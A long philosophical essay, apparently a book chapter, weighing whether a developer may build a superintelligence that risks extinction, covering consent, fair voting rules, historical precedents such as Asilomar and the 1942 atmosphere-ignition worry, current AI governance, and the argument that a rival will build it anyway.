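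Sven Ove Hansson thinks everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. A pedestrian who never drives still benefits from roads, because ambulances and buses use them, but a village does not benefit from a factory that pollutes its water and sends all the goods and profits elsewhere.

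Hansson's condition can go unmet even when average life expectancy rises. Suppose Ana's treatments reach only half the world. By her estimate, the average still rises from 40 years to 49, but for people in the other half it drops from 40 to 39.2, because they bear the risk without getting the treatments. To meet the condition, she would have to guarantee, before the launch, that everyone would have access, and the guarantee would have to bind whoever controlled the system afterwards.

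A fair system must also have a good reason for giving Ana a privilege that it refuses to similar people. Millions of people can drive without making the roads unbearably dangerous. But if fifty builders each imposed a separate 2% risk of killing everyone, humanity would have only a 36% chance of surviving them all. Even if survival meant 60 more years of life for everyone, people could expect only about 22 on average. So Ana needs a reason why she should be one of the few allowed to take this risk.

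Societies usually compensate the victims of the risks they allow. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that Frick's approach can't explain why they should. On that approach, a pedestrian hit by a car seems to have no complaint if allowing cars was in her interest beforehand. Most people would disagree and expect the driver's insurance to pay. Ana could insure people against losing their jobs, but not against extinction. Since she couldn't compensate them for extinction, people can reasonably ask for a lower risk or a larger benefit.

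### The child and the dying patient

So far, everyone has had 40 years to lose. We now return to the woman with five years left, here a dying patient, and the healthy child with 70. As before, success adds 20 years to each life, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The table ignores the small chance that the child dies of something else while waiting.

| Average years of life left | Patient | Child |
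|---|---|---|
| Never build | 5 | 70 |
| Build now, risk 2% | 24.5 | 88.2 |
| Build now, risk 30% | 17.5 | 63.0 |
| Wait 15 years, risk now 2% | 5 | 89.7 |
| Wait 15 years, risk now 30% | 5 | 85.4 |

If the choice is to build the system now or never, the child and the patient both gain from building it at a 2% risk. At a 30% risk, the child loses 7 years on average and the patient gains 12.5. If we measure complaints by average years, the patient's complaint against not building is stronger than the child's complaint against building.

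The answer changes if Ana can wait. The child's extra years come at the end of her life, so the child can wait 15 years for a safer system and lose almost nothing, but the patient will be dead by then. If Ana is right about the risk, the patient loses 19.5 years by waiting and the child gains only 1.5. If Ben is right, the patient loses 12.5 years and the child gains 22. The two complaints are equally strong at a risk of about 20%. If both people are cautious and use *p*², as in the discussion of risk attitudes, the complaints are equally strong at about 11%.

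A year of life may also matter more to someone who is worse off, but people disagree about who that is. The patient has fewer years left, while the child has lived fewer. Bostrom doubts that having lived longer weakens a person's claim. Suppose a disease will kill a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old when each reaches 30, and there is only one dose of a medicine that would let either of them live to 50. It would be odd to say that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because she is younger.

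Some people think about 70 years is a full life and further years add little. If so, an elderly patient has less to gain from the system, and the child, who has not had 70 years, has more reason to fear it. Bostrom suspects that people who think this are confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He mentions a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Many dying patients are young, and the idea of a full life gives no reason to put them second.

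The child might say that her complaint is of a more serious kind, because Ana would kill her, whereas a disease would kill the patient. Thomson thinks people have a claim not to be harmed but no claim to be saved. The patient can reply that Ben is stopping someone who would save her, which is worse than failing to save her himself. Pulling a lifeguard out of the water is worse than standing on the beach doing nothing. But it may be right to stop a lifeguard whose speedboat is likely to run over other swimmers. Ben's case for stopping the rescue is therefore stronger if the risk is 30% than if it is 2%.

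The patient also has an advantage because everyone knows who she is. Hansson observes that societies spend far more to save trapped miners than to prevent the same number of deaths among unknown people, and that this is hard to defend because the suffering is the same. Ana should not give the patient priority just because her face is on the news.

### Why humanity is not like one patient

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to surgery seems to assume that someone can weigh these complaints together. One reader objected that he had left out the patient's preferences, as if a planner who cared only about total well-being would decide when to operate. People might also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, or just want to live in a world they understand.

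Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that working out what each choice would mean for them can still help, whoever ought to decide. He expected the real decision to come from processes that were neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thought it useful to ask how people might influence them. On understanding the world, he said most people already don't know how their devices work, and that AI might explain things better. He had warned readers at the start that other important factors would affect the best date.

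This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. A patient can study a surgeon's survival figures and still refuse the operation. But humanity is not one person, so it can't agree or refuse in the same way.

Suppose forty patients on a ward are connected to one machine, so that the surgeon must operate on all of them or none. Some are dying, some have only a broken toe, and a few are children. A single patient would bear both the risk of death and the chance of a cure, and she could decide whether the cure was worth the danger. But if the surgeon averages the outcomes across the ward, one patient's gain offsets another's loss. Since no patient can leave or have the operation alone, somebody will not get what they chose, whatever the surgeon does.

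### Agreement in theory and by majority

Since Ana can't get everyone's consent, she may argue that reasonable people would agree if she asked them. Hypothetical consent can show that an offer is reasonable, but it gives people no power over the terms. Suppose you would have sold your bicycle for £100, and I take it while you are out and leave £100 on the table. You have not sold it to me. You might have asked for £150 or made me wait until you had bought another.

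The assumption that a reasonable person would consent can justify operating on an unconscious patient, but it can't override a conscious adult's refusal. Likewise, Ana can't count people who refuse as agreeing just because she thinks they are wrong.

She might ask for majority support instead. *Numbers without aggregation* (2023) considers a rescuer who can save either a larger group or a smaller one. It argues that the people in danger have a claim to a say because of what they stand to lose, so the rescuer should do what they would decide if each had an equal vote. This respects everyone without adding up their interests.

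If people voted to maximise their own average lifespan, everyone would support Ana at a 2% risk. At 30%, people with less than about 47 years left would support her. If life expectancy is 73, these are people over about 26, who make up more than half the world's population and would outvote the young even if children could vote. If everyone used *p*², only people with less than about 19 years left would support her, and she would lose.

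However, the voters in the rescue example are all already in danger. Ana's patients are too, but the healthy child is not in the same danger until Ana puts her in it. Passengers on a sinking ship may vote on where to send the only lifeboat, but not on whether to take a life jacket from someone already wearing one.

A majority vote never to build would have a similar problem, because the dying patient has not agreed to give up her chance of a cure. One decision has to cover everyone, so a fair say may be as close to consent as each person can get. But people who lose the vote have not consented, so Ana would still owe them her reasons, a limit on the danger and a share of the benefits. She could not ignore the child's complaint, however large the majority.

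### Children and people not yet born

Parents can agree to an operation for a child if it is in her interest. But if the operation can safely wait, there is good reason to let her decide when she grows up. By Ana's estimate, waiting 15 years makes little difference to the child's life expectancy, and by then she can speak for herself. So even at a 2% risk, someone representing only the children would ask for a delay, while someone representing the patients would refuse. At that risk, the patients have much more to lose than the children.

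People who are not yet born can't agree to anything, and if a powerful AI system kills everyone, they will never exist to be wronged. If the system succeeds, future people will have to live with it. But even they may find it hard to say that an early launch made them worse off, because different people would have been born if the launch had come later. Someone who thinks the loss of future generations is terrible therefore needs the impersonal view, which holds that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no one in particular.

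Living people can still object on their own behalf if they want humanity to continue. Bostrom's readers disagreed about how much people want this. One pointed out that governments plan to store nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years. Another replied that birth rates are falling, that emissions keep rising, and that in a survey by Schubert and colleagues, people who were asked directly did not find extinction uniquely bad. The first reader answered that people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still care whether there are any. A woman of 80 with no children may want the world to go on after she dies, and Ana would be putting that at risk too.

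## Choosing a procedure to settle the disagreement

The dying patient wants Ana to build the system at once, the child's guardian wants her to wait, and the woman of 80 wants the world to outlast her. They may still disagree after hearing every argument, but the same decision will affect them all.

Many disagreements can go on for ever without doing harm. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, mentions the meaning of *Hamlet*, about which every reader can keep their own opinion. But a country has to either apply a disputed law or not, so people need what Waldron calls "a basis for common action when action is necessary", even though they will go on disagreeing. Latham-Gambi explains in *The Circumstances of Politics* that Waldron thinks all modern politics takes place under these conditions.

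A procedure can settle a disagreement only if people can follow it without first agreeing on the answer. Waldron considers the rule that a parliament's decisions should stand unless they violate rights. That rule fails because people disagree about which decisions violate rights. The rule that Ana may build unless her system is too dangerous fails for the same reason, since she and Ben would apply it and reach different answers.

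If a parliament decides, someone on the losing side can fairly ask why its members made the decision, and why they did not give more weight to those who agreed with her. Waldron can answer the first question by saying that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing the members. He can answer the second by saying that a majority vote favours neither side in advance, and gives each person's opinion as much weight as it can have without outweighing someone else's. Ana could not give these answers if she decided alone, nor could Ben if he had a veto.

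But people can disagree about procedures too. The philosopher Estlund suspects that Waldron's views are inconsistent, because if authority had to be acceptable to every reasonable person, widespread disagreement would lead towards anarchism. One way to avoid this is to accept that a procedure can be justified to someone who still reasonably objects to it. For example, Ben might prefer a different voting rule but admit that the current one treats him fairly.

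Rawls (1997) adds in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* that when officials and candidates argue about basic questions of justice, they should give reasons that other people, as free and equal citizens, could reasonably accept. It isn't enough that others can understand the reasons, since the theologian Michael Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake. If everyone argues as Rawls recommends, a law passed by a majority binds even those who think a different law would have been more reasonable.

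Ana could therefore appeal to longer lives, but not to a belief that machines are destined to replace us. Ben could appeal to the danger, but not to a religious doctrine that only God may create minds. This restriction excludes some bad arguments but doesn't settle the dispute, because anyone could accept both living longer and not dying suddenly as reasons.

### Should everyone affected have a vote?

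Waldron and Rawls write about a single democratic country, but Ana's system would affect everyone on Earth. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, discuss a similar case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from an enormous gun. This gives some countries milder weather and others worse storms. Even if every American supported him, people in the countries with worse storms could complain that they had no say. According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it.

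The philosopher Robert Goodin gives one of the best-known defences of this principle. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), he argues that people vote with their neighbours only because neighbours used to be the people who affected them most often and most deeply. Now that people can seriously affect others on the far side of the world, the same reasoning supports giving some of those others a vote. Fung and Gray report that he had already gone further in 2007, arguing that everyone should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

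The all-affected principle seems to give everyone a say in everything. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, borrows an example from Nozick in which four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Similarly, Harvard turned down 35,315 applicants in 2016, more than its students and academic staff combined, so the applicants could have admitted themselves if they had had a vote.

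Stilz replies that some choices are within a person's rights even when they affect other people, and that justice limits those rights. The woman may refuse all four men, and Harvard may reject most applicants but may not reject anyone because of their race. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin also accepts limits on what people may put to a vote, though not, in an ideal world, on who may vote. The objection therefore works against putting everything to a vote, but it doesn't protect Ana, because exposing strangers to a risk of death, unlike refusing to marry someone, is not within her rights.

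The people at risk might be better off with a say other than a vote. Stilz imagines factories in Peru whose smoke drifts into Bolivia. If both countries voted together, 30 million Peruvians could outvote 10 million Bolivians and keep polluting. An international commission that listened to the Bolivians and let them appeal might treat them more fairly. Stilz also doubts a global democracy would work well at present, because voters know little about distant countries and care more about their own.

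Another procedure gives more votes to people with more at stake, an option Angell and Huseby examine in *The All Affected Principle*. Suppose four dying patients and five healthy children, speaking through their guardians, vote on whether Ana should build now or never. At a 30% risk, building now gains each patient 12.5 years on average and loses each child 7. With one vote each, the children win by five to four. If votes are weighted by the years at stake, the patients win by 50 to 35. At a 2% risk, the children gain too, so everyone would vote to build now and weighting would not change the result. Ana and Ben would therefore have to agree on the risk before they could work out how much each vote should count.

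### Comparing voting rules

A procedure should also avoid mistakes. The table compares the rules that the 15 people in the earlier example could use if they all follow their own judgement. Each person is right about a project 75% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Chance that a bad project goes ahead | Chance that a good project is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may go ahead | 98.7% | Almost 0% |
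| One person decides for everyone | 25% | 25% |
| 8 of 15 must agree | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 of 15 must agree | 0.08% | 15% |
| 12 of 15 must agree | 0.001% | 54% |
| Any one may block | Almost 0% | 98.7% |

The majority does well because eight people rarely make the same mistake by chance. This is an example of a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, which states that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as the reverse of this theorem.

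However, real judges often share their errors. Suppose that in one case out of five, all 15 rely on the same safety test, so they all give the same answer, which is right 75% of the time. The majority is then wrong in about 6.4% of all cases, and adding judges cannot bring this below 5%. If misleading evidence makes each judge right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 79% of the time. A panel on Ana's system would do better with judges who use different methods than with many judges from similar laboratories.

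A simple majority also treats wrongly approving a project and wrongly refusing one as equally bad. If good and bad projects are equally common, the odds that a project is good are only 3 to 1 after a vote of eight to seven in favour. They rise to 27 to 1 at nine to six and 243 to 1 at ten to five. The judges should approve a project only if these odds are greater than the harm of a wrong approval divided by the harm of a wrong refusal.

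Suppose Ana's system is either safe or certain to kill everyone. If we count only people alive now, wrongly approving it takes 40 years from each of them, and wrongly banning it forever takes 20. Wrong approval is then twice as bad, so eight votes are enough. If humanity's future is worth another 100 years per person, wrong approval is seven times as bad, and the panel should require nine votes. If a refusal only delays the system by a year, each person loses about half a year. Wrong approval is then 80 times as bad even without counting the future, and the panel should require ten votes.

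Requiring a *supermajority*, meaning more votes than a bare majority, is therefore most reasonable when people can reverse a refusal but not an approval. The case for it weakens if the panel keeps refusing, because the years of delay add up.

These thresholds assume even odds before the vote. Someone who started from Ana's 2% and counted the future would be satisfied with seven votes out of 15, a minority. So Ana and Ben may disagree about the voting rule for the same reason they disagree about building. They should choose the rule before either of them knows how the judges will vote.

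### Should only the builders vote?

The unilateralist's curse arises among people who could each act alone, so a vote among them is a natural way to settle the disagreement. They are few, and they understand the technology. If five laboratories could each build the system and agreed to follow the majority, the most optimistic one would no longer decide for the rest.

If only builders vote, they may accept more risk than the public would, just as five factory owners voting on how much smoke to release may choose more than the town would accept. Builders also tend to be optimists. If each has a 50% chance of approving a bad project, a majority will approve it half the time, however many builders vote. Builders should give evidence, because they know things outsiders don't, but they should not be the only voters.

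### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Scientists have already had to decide whether to take a risk on behalf of everyone. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller told a small group in Berkeley, California, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. This would release energy, which might heat the surrounding air until more nitrogen fused, and so on around the world.

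The reaction could spread only if the air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Hans Bethe calculated that it would lose energy faster, so the reaction would die out. The physicists told Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, and the work continued. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945. In a secret report the following year, Teller and two colleagues again found that the losses would exceed the gains, though they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated.

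The physicists were right, and they were better judges of the question than any voter would have been. They also had a reason for secrecy, since they were at war and feared that Germany would build a bomb first. But nobody outside the project could check their work or help decide how much risk was acceptable.

Experts in a secret project can also all make the same mistake. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released about 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would barely react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died.

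Ana's case for relying on insiders is weaker than the wartime physicists' case was. The physicists could compare two quantities using well-established physics, and those who studied the calculation came to agree. Ana and Ben have no comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do, and they still disagree.

### The scientists who stopped

Biologists handled a similar problem more openly. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, and the result is called *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours and put it into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

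In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have made bacteria resistant to more antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and the other involved DNA from animal viruses. The pause was voluntary, but researchers seem to have respected it.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most research on recombinant DNA, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They also ruled out a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these agreements into rules for the research it funded, and it later relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

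This gave the worried scientists a pause and the others a date for a meeting that could end it, both of which were reasonable to ask for. But most of the people at Asilomar were researchers who wanted to continue their work, and they kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering humans off the agenda.

The public had more say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted some of the research in 1976 and set up a review board of residents who did not work in the field. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed. This suggests that ordinary people can study a technical risk without simply banning the work.

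AI development would be harder to pause than the biologists' research was. They could wait a few months without losing large sums, and many of them relied on public money, which gave the government a way to enforce the rules. They could also start with harmless experiments and weakened bacteria, while Ana may have no equally safe way to start.

### Who decides about AI now?

At the end of 2026, AI companies still make most of these decisions themselves. Some have boards that could in theory overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. At Meta, the founder Mark Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes.

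Companies can also change their own rules, so their promises give the public little control. Anthropic used to say that it would delay research it considered potentially dangerous. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped this commitment for cases where it would be delaying alone and believed it had no significant lead over a competitor.

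Governments have more power than they usually use. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that Congress has not regulated AI and that President Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, although he has said he is open to more guardrails. The Democrats, who won back Congress in November, want to regulate it. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) describes a direct intervention by the federal government, which suspended Anthropic's model Mythos 5. A single official can also stop a law, as California's governor did in 2024 when he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

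### Scientific consensus and public support

In October 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 30,000 people soon signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the former Democratic official Susan Rice.

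The two conditions address the two things Ana and Ben may disagree about. Scientists would judge how large the danger is, and the public would decide how much of it to accept.

The one-sentence statement does not define consensus. Signatories could propose, for example, that at least 80% of a panel must put the risk of extinction below 1%. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 would not have met that standard, since their median estimate was 5% or 10%. On a panel of 15, the standard would require 12 judges to agree, and the table shows that such a rule can stop a good project more than half the time.

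The choice of panel matters as much as the percentage, because either side could fill it with its own people, such as the builders' employees or campaigners who object. A fairer panel would have some members nominated by each side and the rest agreed on by both, including people who neither build AI nor campaign against it. Both sides should also agree in advance on what evidence the panel will consider and when it will vote.

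Recent American polls give some idea of public support:

| Poll | Result |
|---|---|
| Associated Press and NORC, October 2026 | 64% think AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 30% would stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% would slow it down |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development |

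*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports the first poll, and the other figures come from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll in which over half of US voters opposed letting companies build superintelligence.

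On these figures, companies racing to build a superintelligence do not have strong public support. But the polls don't show public support for a permanent ban either. They also cover only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population, and they don't measure whether people would accept a 2% risk of extinction for another 20 years of life.

A better test would be to ask people in many countries that question after they had heard from both sides. A *citizens' assembly*, a group chosen by lot to study a question and make recommendations, could do this. Parliaments could then decide how much support to require. Requiring two-thirds support in every large region of the world would protect small countries better than requiring a global majority, but it would also let one region block everyone else.

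### Asking a court to stop it

Litigation is another route. On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a San Francisco court to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. Swenson reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and include the development of superintelligence among the practices they consider unlawful. The day after the filing, no court had ruled and none of the companies had filed a response.

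A court can act when politicians won't, and it can make companies hand over evidence. But Waldron warns that judges spend much of their time on precedents and the wording of laws, and may say little about the underlying moral question. He compares the US Supreme Court's 1973 ruling on abortion with a 1966 debate on the subject in the British Parliament. Members of Parliament argued directly about the status of the fetus and the situation of pregnant women, and even opponents who could see they were losing praised how others had listened to them.

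The same thing could happen in San Francisco. The judge has to decide whether the companies have broken California's law, not how much risk eight billion people should accept. If judges in several places could each order a halt, the most worried judge might decide for everyone.

International law might offer broader protection. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because of the danger of extinction. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, and on the right to life, which requires governments to protect people as well as not kill them. They note that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI deals directly with extinction.

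Their argument gives Ben a good reply to anyone who says that governments have no business interfering. It doesn't settle whether governments should ban Ana's system, delay it or inspect it. Lawyers still disagree about what the precautionary principle requires, and dying patients have a right to life too. A duty to regulate also does little for people if their governments ignore it and nobody can enforce it.

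### The case against public control

Ana may answer that governments would make worse decisions than she would. Voters can panic, and politicians may not understand the technology. People blame an official who approves a disaster, but few notice the patients who die because an official delayed a cure. Regulators therefore have a reason to be too cautious, and a slow procedure has all the harms of a pause.

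She can add that people who distrust companies do not necessarily trust politicians. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders report, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party was better at dealing with it.

An international authority could be even more dangerous. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, criticised the *Statement on Superintelligence* partly because he thought that enforcing a worldwide ban would need a global body with almost unchecked power. If that body later decided to build a superintelligence for itself, perhaps nobody could stop it. Supporters of the statement reply that governments ban other unsafe products without taking control of everything. They add that people can agree on a goal before working out the details, just as campaigners against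 child labour did not have to define "child" first.

Ball's worry is a reason to limit the authority's powers. The authority might control only the largest computing centres, publish the reasons for its decisions, allow appeals, and need a new vote every few years to continue. These limits would make it less dangerous but also easier to evade.

Ana's other criticisms show that public bodies make mistakes, but not that she would make fewer. Her company is prone to panic, rivalry and bad judgement too, and the public cannot vote her out. If she thinks regulators are too cautious, she can ask for deadlines and for patients to have seats on the panel.

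Ana and Ben could accept a procedure in which an independent panel estimates the risk and elected governments decide how much risk is acceptable. Switching on the system would require a supermajority. Ana would wait only until a fixed date, when the governments would have to approve the system, refuse it or explain what further evidence they needed. Neither person's judgement would have priority, and either might lose. The procedure would bind Ana only if her government took part, and it would not bind a laboratory in a country that stayed out.

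## Testing the claim that someone else will build it anyway

Ana may say that the procedure is pointless if a laboratory stays outside the agreement. If she waits for the panel and the vote, a less careful developer may build the system first. Her waiting would then protect nobody, and it might put people in more danger because they would get the less careful developer's system instead of hers.

Anthropic makes this argument in the constitution it has written for its AI model Claude, where it describes developing a potentially dangerous technology as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company thinks it "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). Its chief executive makes a similar point about governments in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building AI may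 simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers" (Amodei, 2026). In an academic paper, *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) argues that developers with better aims should not hold back too much, because well-funded developers with worse aims will carry on almost unhindered.

### How likely must the rival be to build?

Suppose Ana and Ben agree, for the sake of argument, that her system has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that a rival's has a 15% chance. They leave the benefits aside, since either system would bring them. If Ana builds hers, the rival gives up. If she stops, the rival builds with probability *q*. Building therefore changes the total risk by

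10% − *q* × 15%.

The result is negative, meaning that building makes people safer, only if *q* is more than two thirds. If the rival is 90% likely to build, stopping leaves a risk of 13.5%, so Ana lowers the risk by 3.5 percentage points by building. If the rival is only 50% likely to build, stopping leaves a risk of 7.5%, so she raises it by 2.5 points. Ana therefore cannot justify building just by saying that somebody else might. The smaller her safety advantage, the surer she has to be that the rival will build. If the rival's risk were 11%, its chance of building would have to be above about 91%.

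This calculation treats the rival's plans as fixed, but Ana's work may change them. Rivals can copy her methods, hire her staff and use her progress to persuade investors. Amodei (2026) admits in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Suppose, as before, that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the rival would need four more years without Ana's work to copy, its risk would fall to 9.8% by launch. That is slightly below hers now, so she could not justify going first even if the rival were certain to build.

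Ana may also lose the race. Or she may win and the rival may launch its system anyway, in which case people face both risks.

A careful developer may make its rivals more careful. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", which he distinguishes from rushing to build a safe system before others build an unsafe one.

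The table shows how these possibilities change the answer. Where Ana might lose the race, it counts only the first system to launch.

| Assumption | Risk if Ana continues | Risk of the rival's system if she stops | Continuing is safer if the rival's chance of building is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana launches and the rival gives up | 10% | 15% | 67% |
| The same, but stopping would delay the rival by two years | 10% | 12.2% | 82% |
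| The same, but stopping would delay the rival by four years | 10% | 9.8% | Never safer |
| Ana has an even chance of launching first | 12.5% | 15% | 83% |
| Ana has an even chance of launching first, and her example cuts the rival's risk to 11% | 10.5% | 15% | 70% |
| Ana launches first, and the rival has an even chance of launching too | 16.8% | 15% | Never safer |

Amodei's evidence for the race to the top is mostly his own experience of recruiting. Companies plausibly copy practices that attract good staff. But the practice that matters most here is holding back a profitable system, which rivals have the least reason to copy.

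### What the race does to agreements

Ana's decision may also affect whether everyone stops. Suppose the rival will build unless an agreement prevents it, and the chance of an agreement is 10% while Ana is racing. The total risk is then 90% of 10%, or 9%. If she stops and the chance of an agreement rises to 40%, the rival builds 60% of the time at a 15% risk, so the total is still 9%. Her withdrawal would therefore have to raise the chance of an agreement by more than 30 percentage points to make people safer, which is a lot to expect from one company.

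But Ana has an option besides racing or withdrawing. She can publicly offer to stop if the others do, and let inspectors check that she keeps her word. She loses little if they refuse, and if they accept, nobody builds the dangerous system. Fear of a rival gives her no reason to reject such an agreement if she can verify that the others are keeping to it.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is acceptable to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that competitors would build it less safely. But he is sure that anyone who does so takes on an even greater responsibility to do everything they can to "change the circumstances".

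Amodei's September essay partly does this. It proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the speed of AI progress, and that democratic governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which examines the filing Anthropic made before it sold shares to the public, concludes that the company will not slow down further unless the whole industry does.

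The response shows why predictions about agreements differ so much. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. Two days later, President Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy". By November, Amodei could report that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. Rivals can evidently agree to inspections, which require little sacrifice, but nobody has yet shown that they will agree to a limit that would lose them the lead.

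### An argument that every developer can use

If Ana may build because her rival would build anyway, her rival may build for the same reason. Suppose five developers all reason like this. Each is right that the others will carry on and that stopping alone would achieve little. Yet if all five stopped, there would be no risk from their systems. The others are determined to build partly because Ana is, so she can't treat their determination as independent of her own.

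Each developer may also think it is the most careful of the five. Suppose all five systems really have a 15% risk, but each developer thinks its own has only 10%. Each will conclude that building makes people safer if the others are more than two thirds likely to build. In fact, none of them makes people safer by building, however likely the others are to build. In *Bengio*, an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) observes that each American company says it is the only one that would use the technology morally. An outside assessor who compared the companies' safety work would be a better judge of this than any of the companies.

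Ana and Ben will disagree about these numbers too. They may both think the rival is 60% likely to build, but Ana puts the risk at 2% if she builds and 10% if the careless rival does. Stopping then leaves a risk of 6%, three times the risk of building. Ben thinks the danger comes mainly from superintelligence itself and much less from who makes it, so he puts the two risks at 30% and 33%. On his estimates, stopping leaves a risk of about 20%, and building raises it by 10 percentage points. The argument about the rival has not settled their dispute, because it depends on risk estimates they already disagreed about.

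Even if Ana's numbers are right, they show only that her system is better than the likely alternative. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says of Anthropic that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". A 10% risk is still ten times the 1% limit that the independent assessors might have set.

Ana has two good replies. The first is that agreements fail. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control, and the plan collapsed within a year. Bengio mentions this as a warning about races, but it also supports Ana's doubt that a treaty will arrive in time. Her second reply is that if all the cautious people abstain, the developers who worry least will decide how much testing to do and what to tell governments. Both replies are strong when the rival is real, close behind and clearly more dangerous,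 but Ana should still look for an agreement and check whether the rival is still there.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice on a smaller scale in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that the research will continue without him. If George refuses, the colleague says, the job will go to a chemist without such scruples, who will probably pursue the work with more zeal.

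If only the results matter, George should take the job, because he would feed his family and slow the research down. Williams thinks George would be right to refuse. On his view, people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, beyond their responsibility for what they fail to stop others from doing. If George had to drop his deepest convictions whenever someone worse was waiting to take his place, he would be living by other people's plans.

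An obvious objection is that George avoids doing wrong himself while other people suffer for it. This objection is much stronger in Ana's case. If the rival is certain to build, the difference between a 15% risk and a 10% risk is 400 million expected deaths, and it would be hard to tell the people in danger that Ana stood aside so that she wouldn't be the one responsible.

But George would be taking a job to slow the work down, whereas Ana would switch on the system herself. She would also be risking the lives of people who have not agreed to it. The rival's plans do not amount to their consent, just as a burglar is not excused because a rougher burglar was coming down the street.

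Ana's case is stronger if there is no other way to protect people. Suppose a drunk man is about to drive the bus full of sleeping passengers across the unsafe bridge. If Ana can stop him only by taking the wheel and driving across more carefully, she may do so, and the passengers would probably thank her. This rival gives her a reason to intervene, but if she could take his keys or wake the passengers, she should do that instead of driving.

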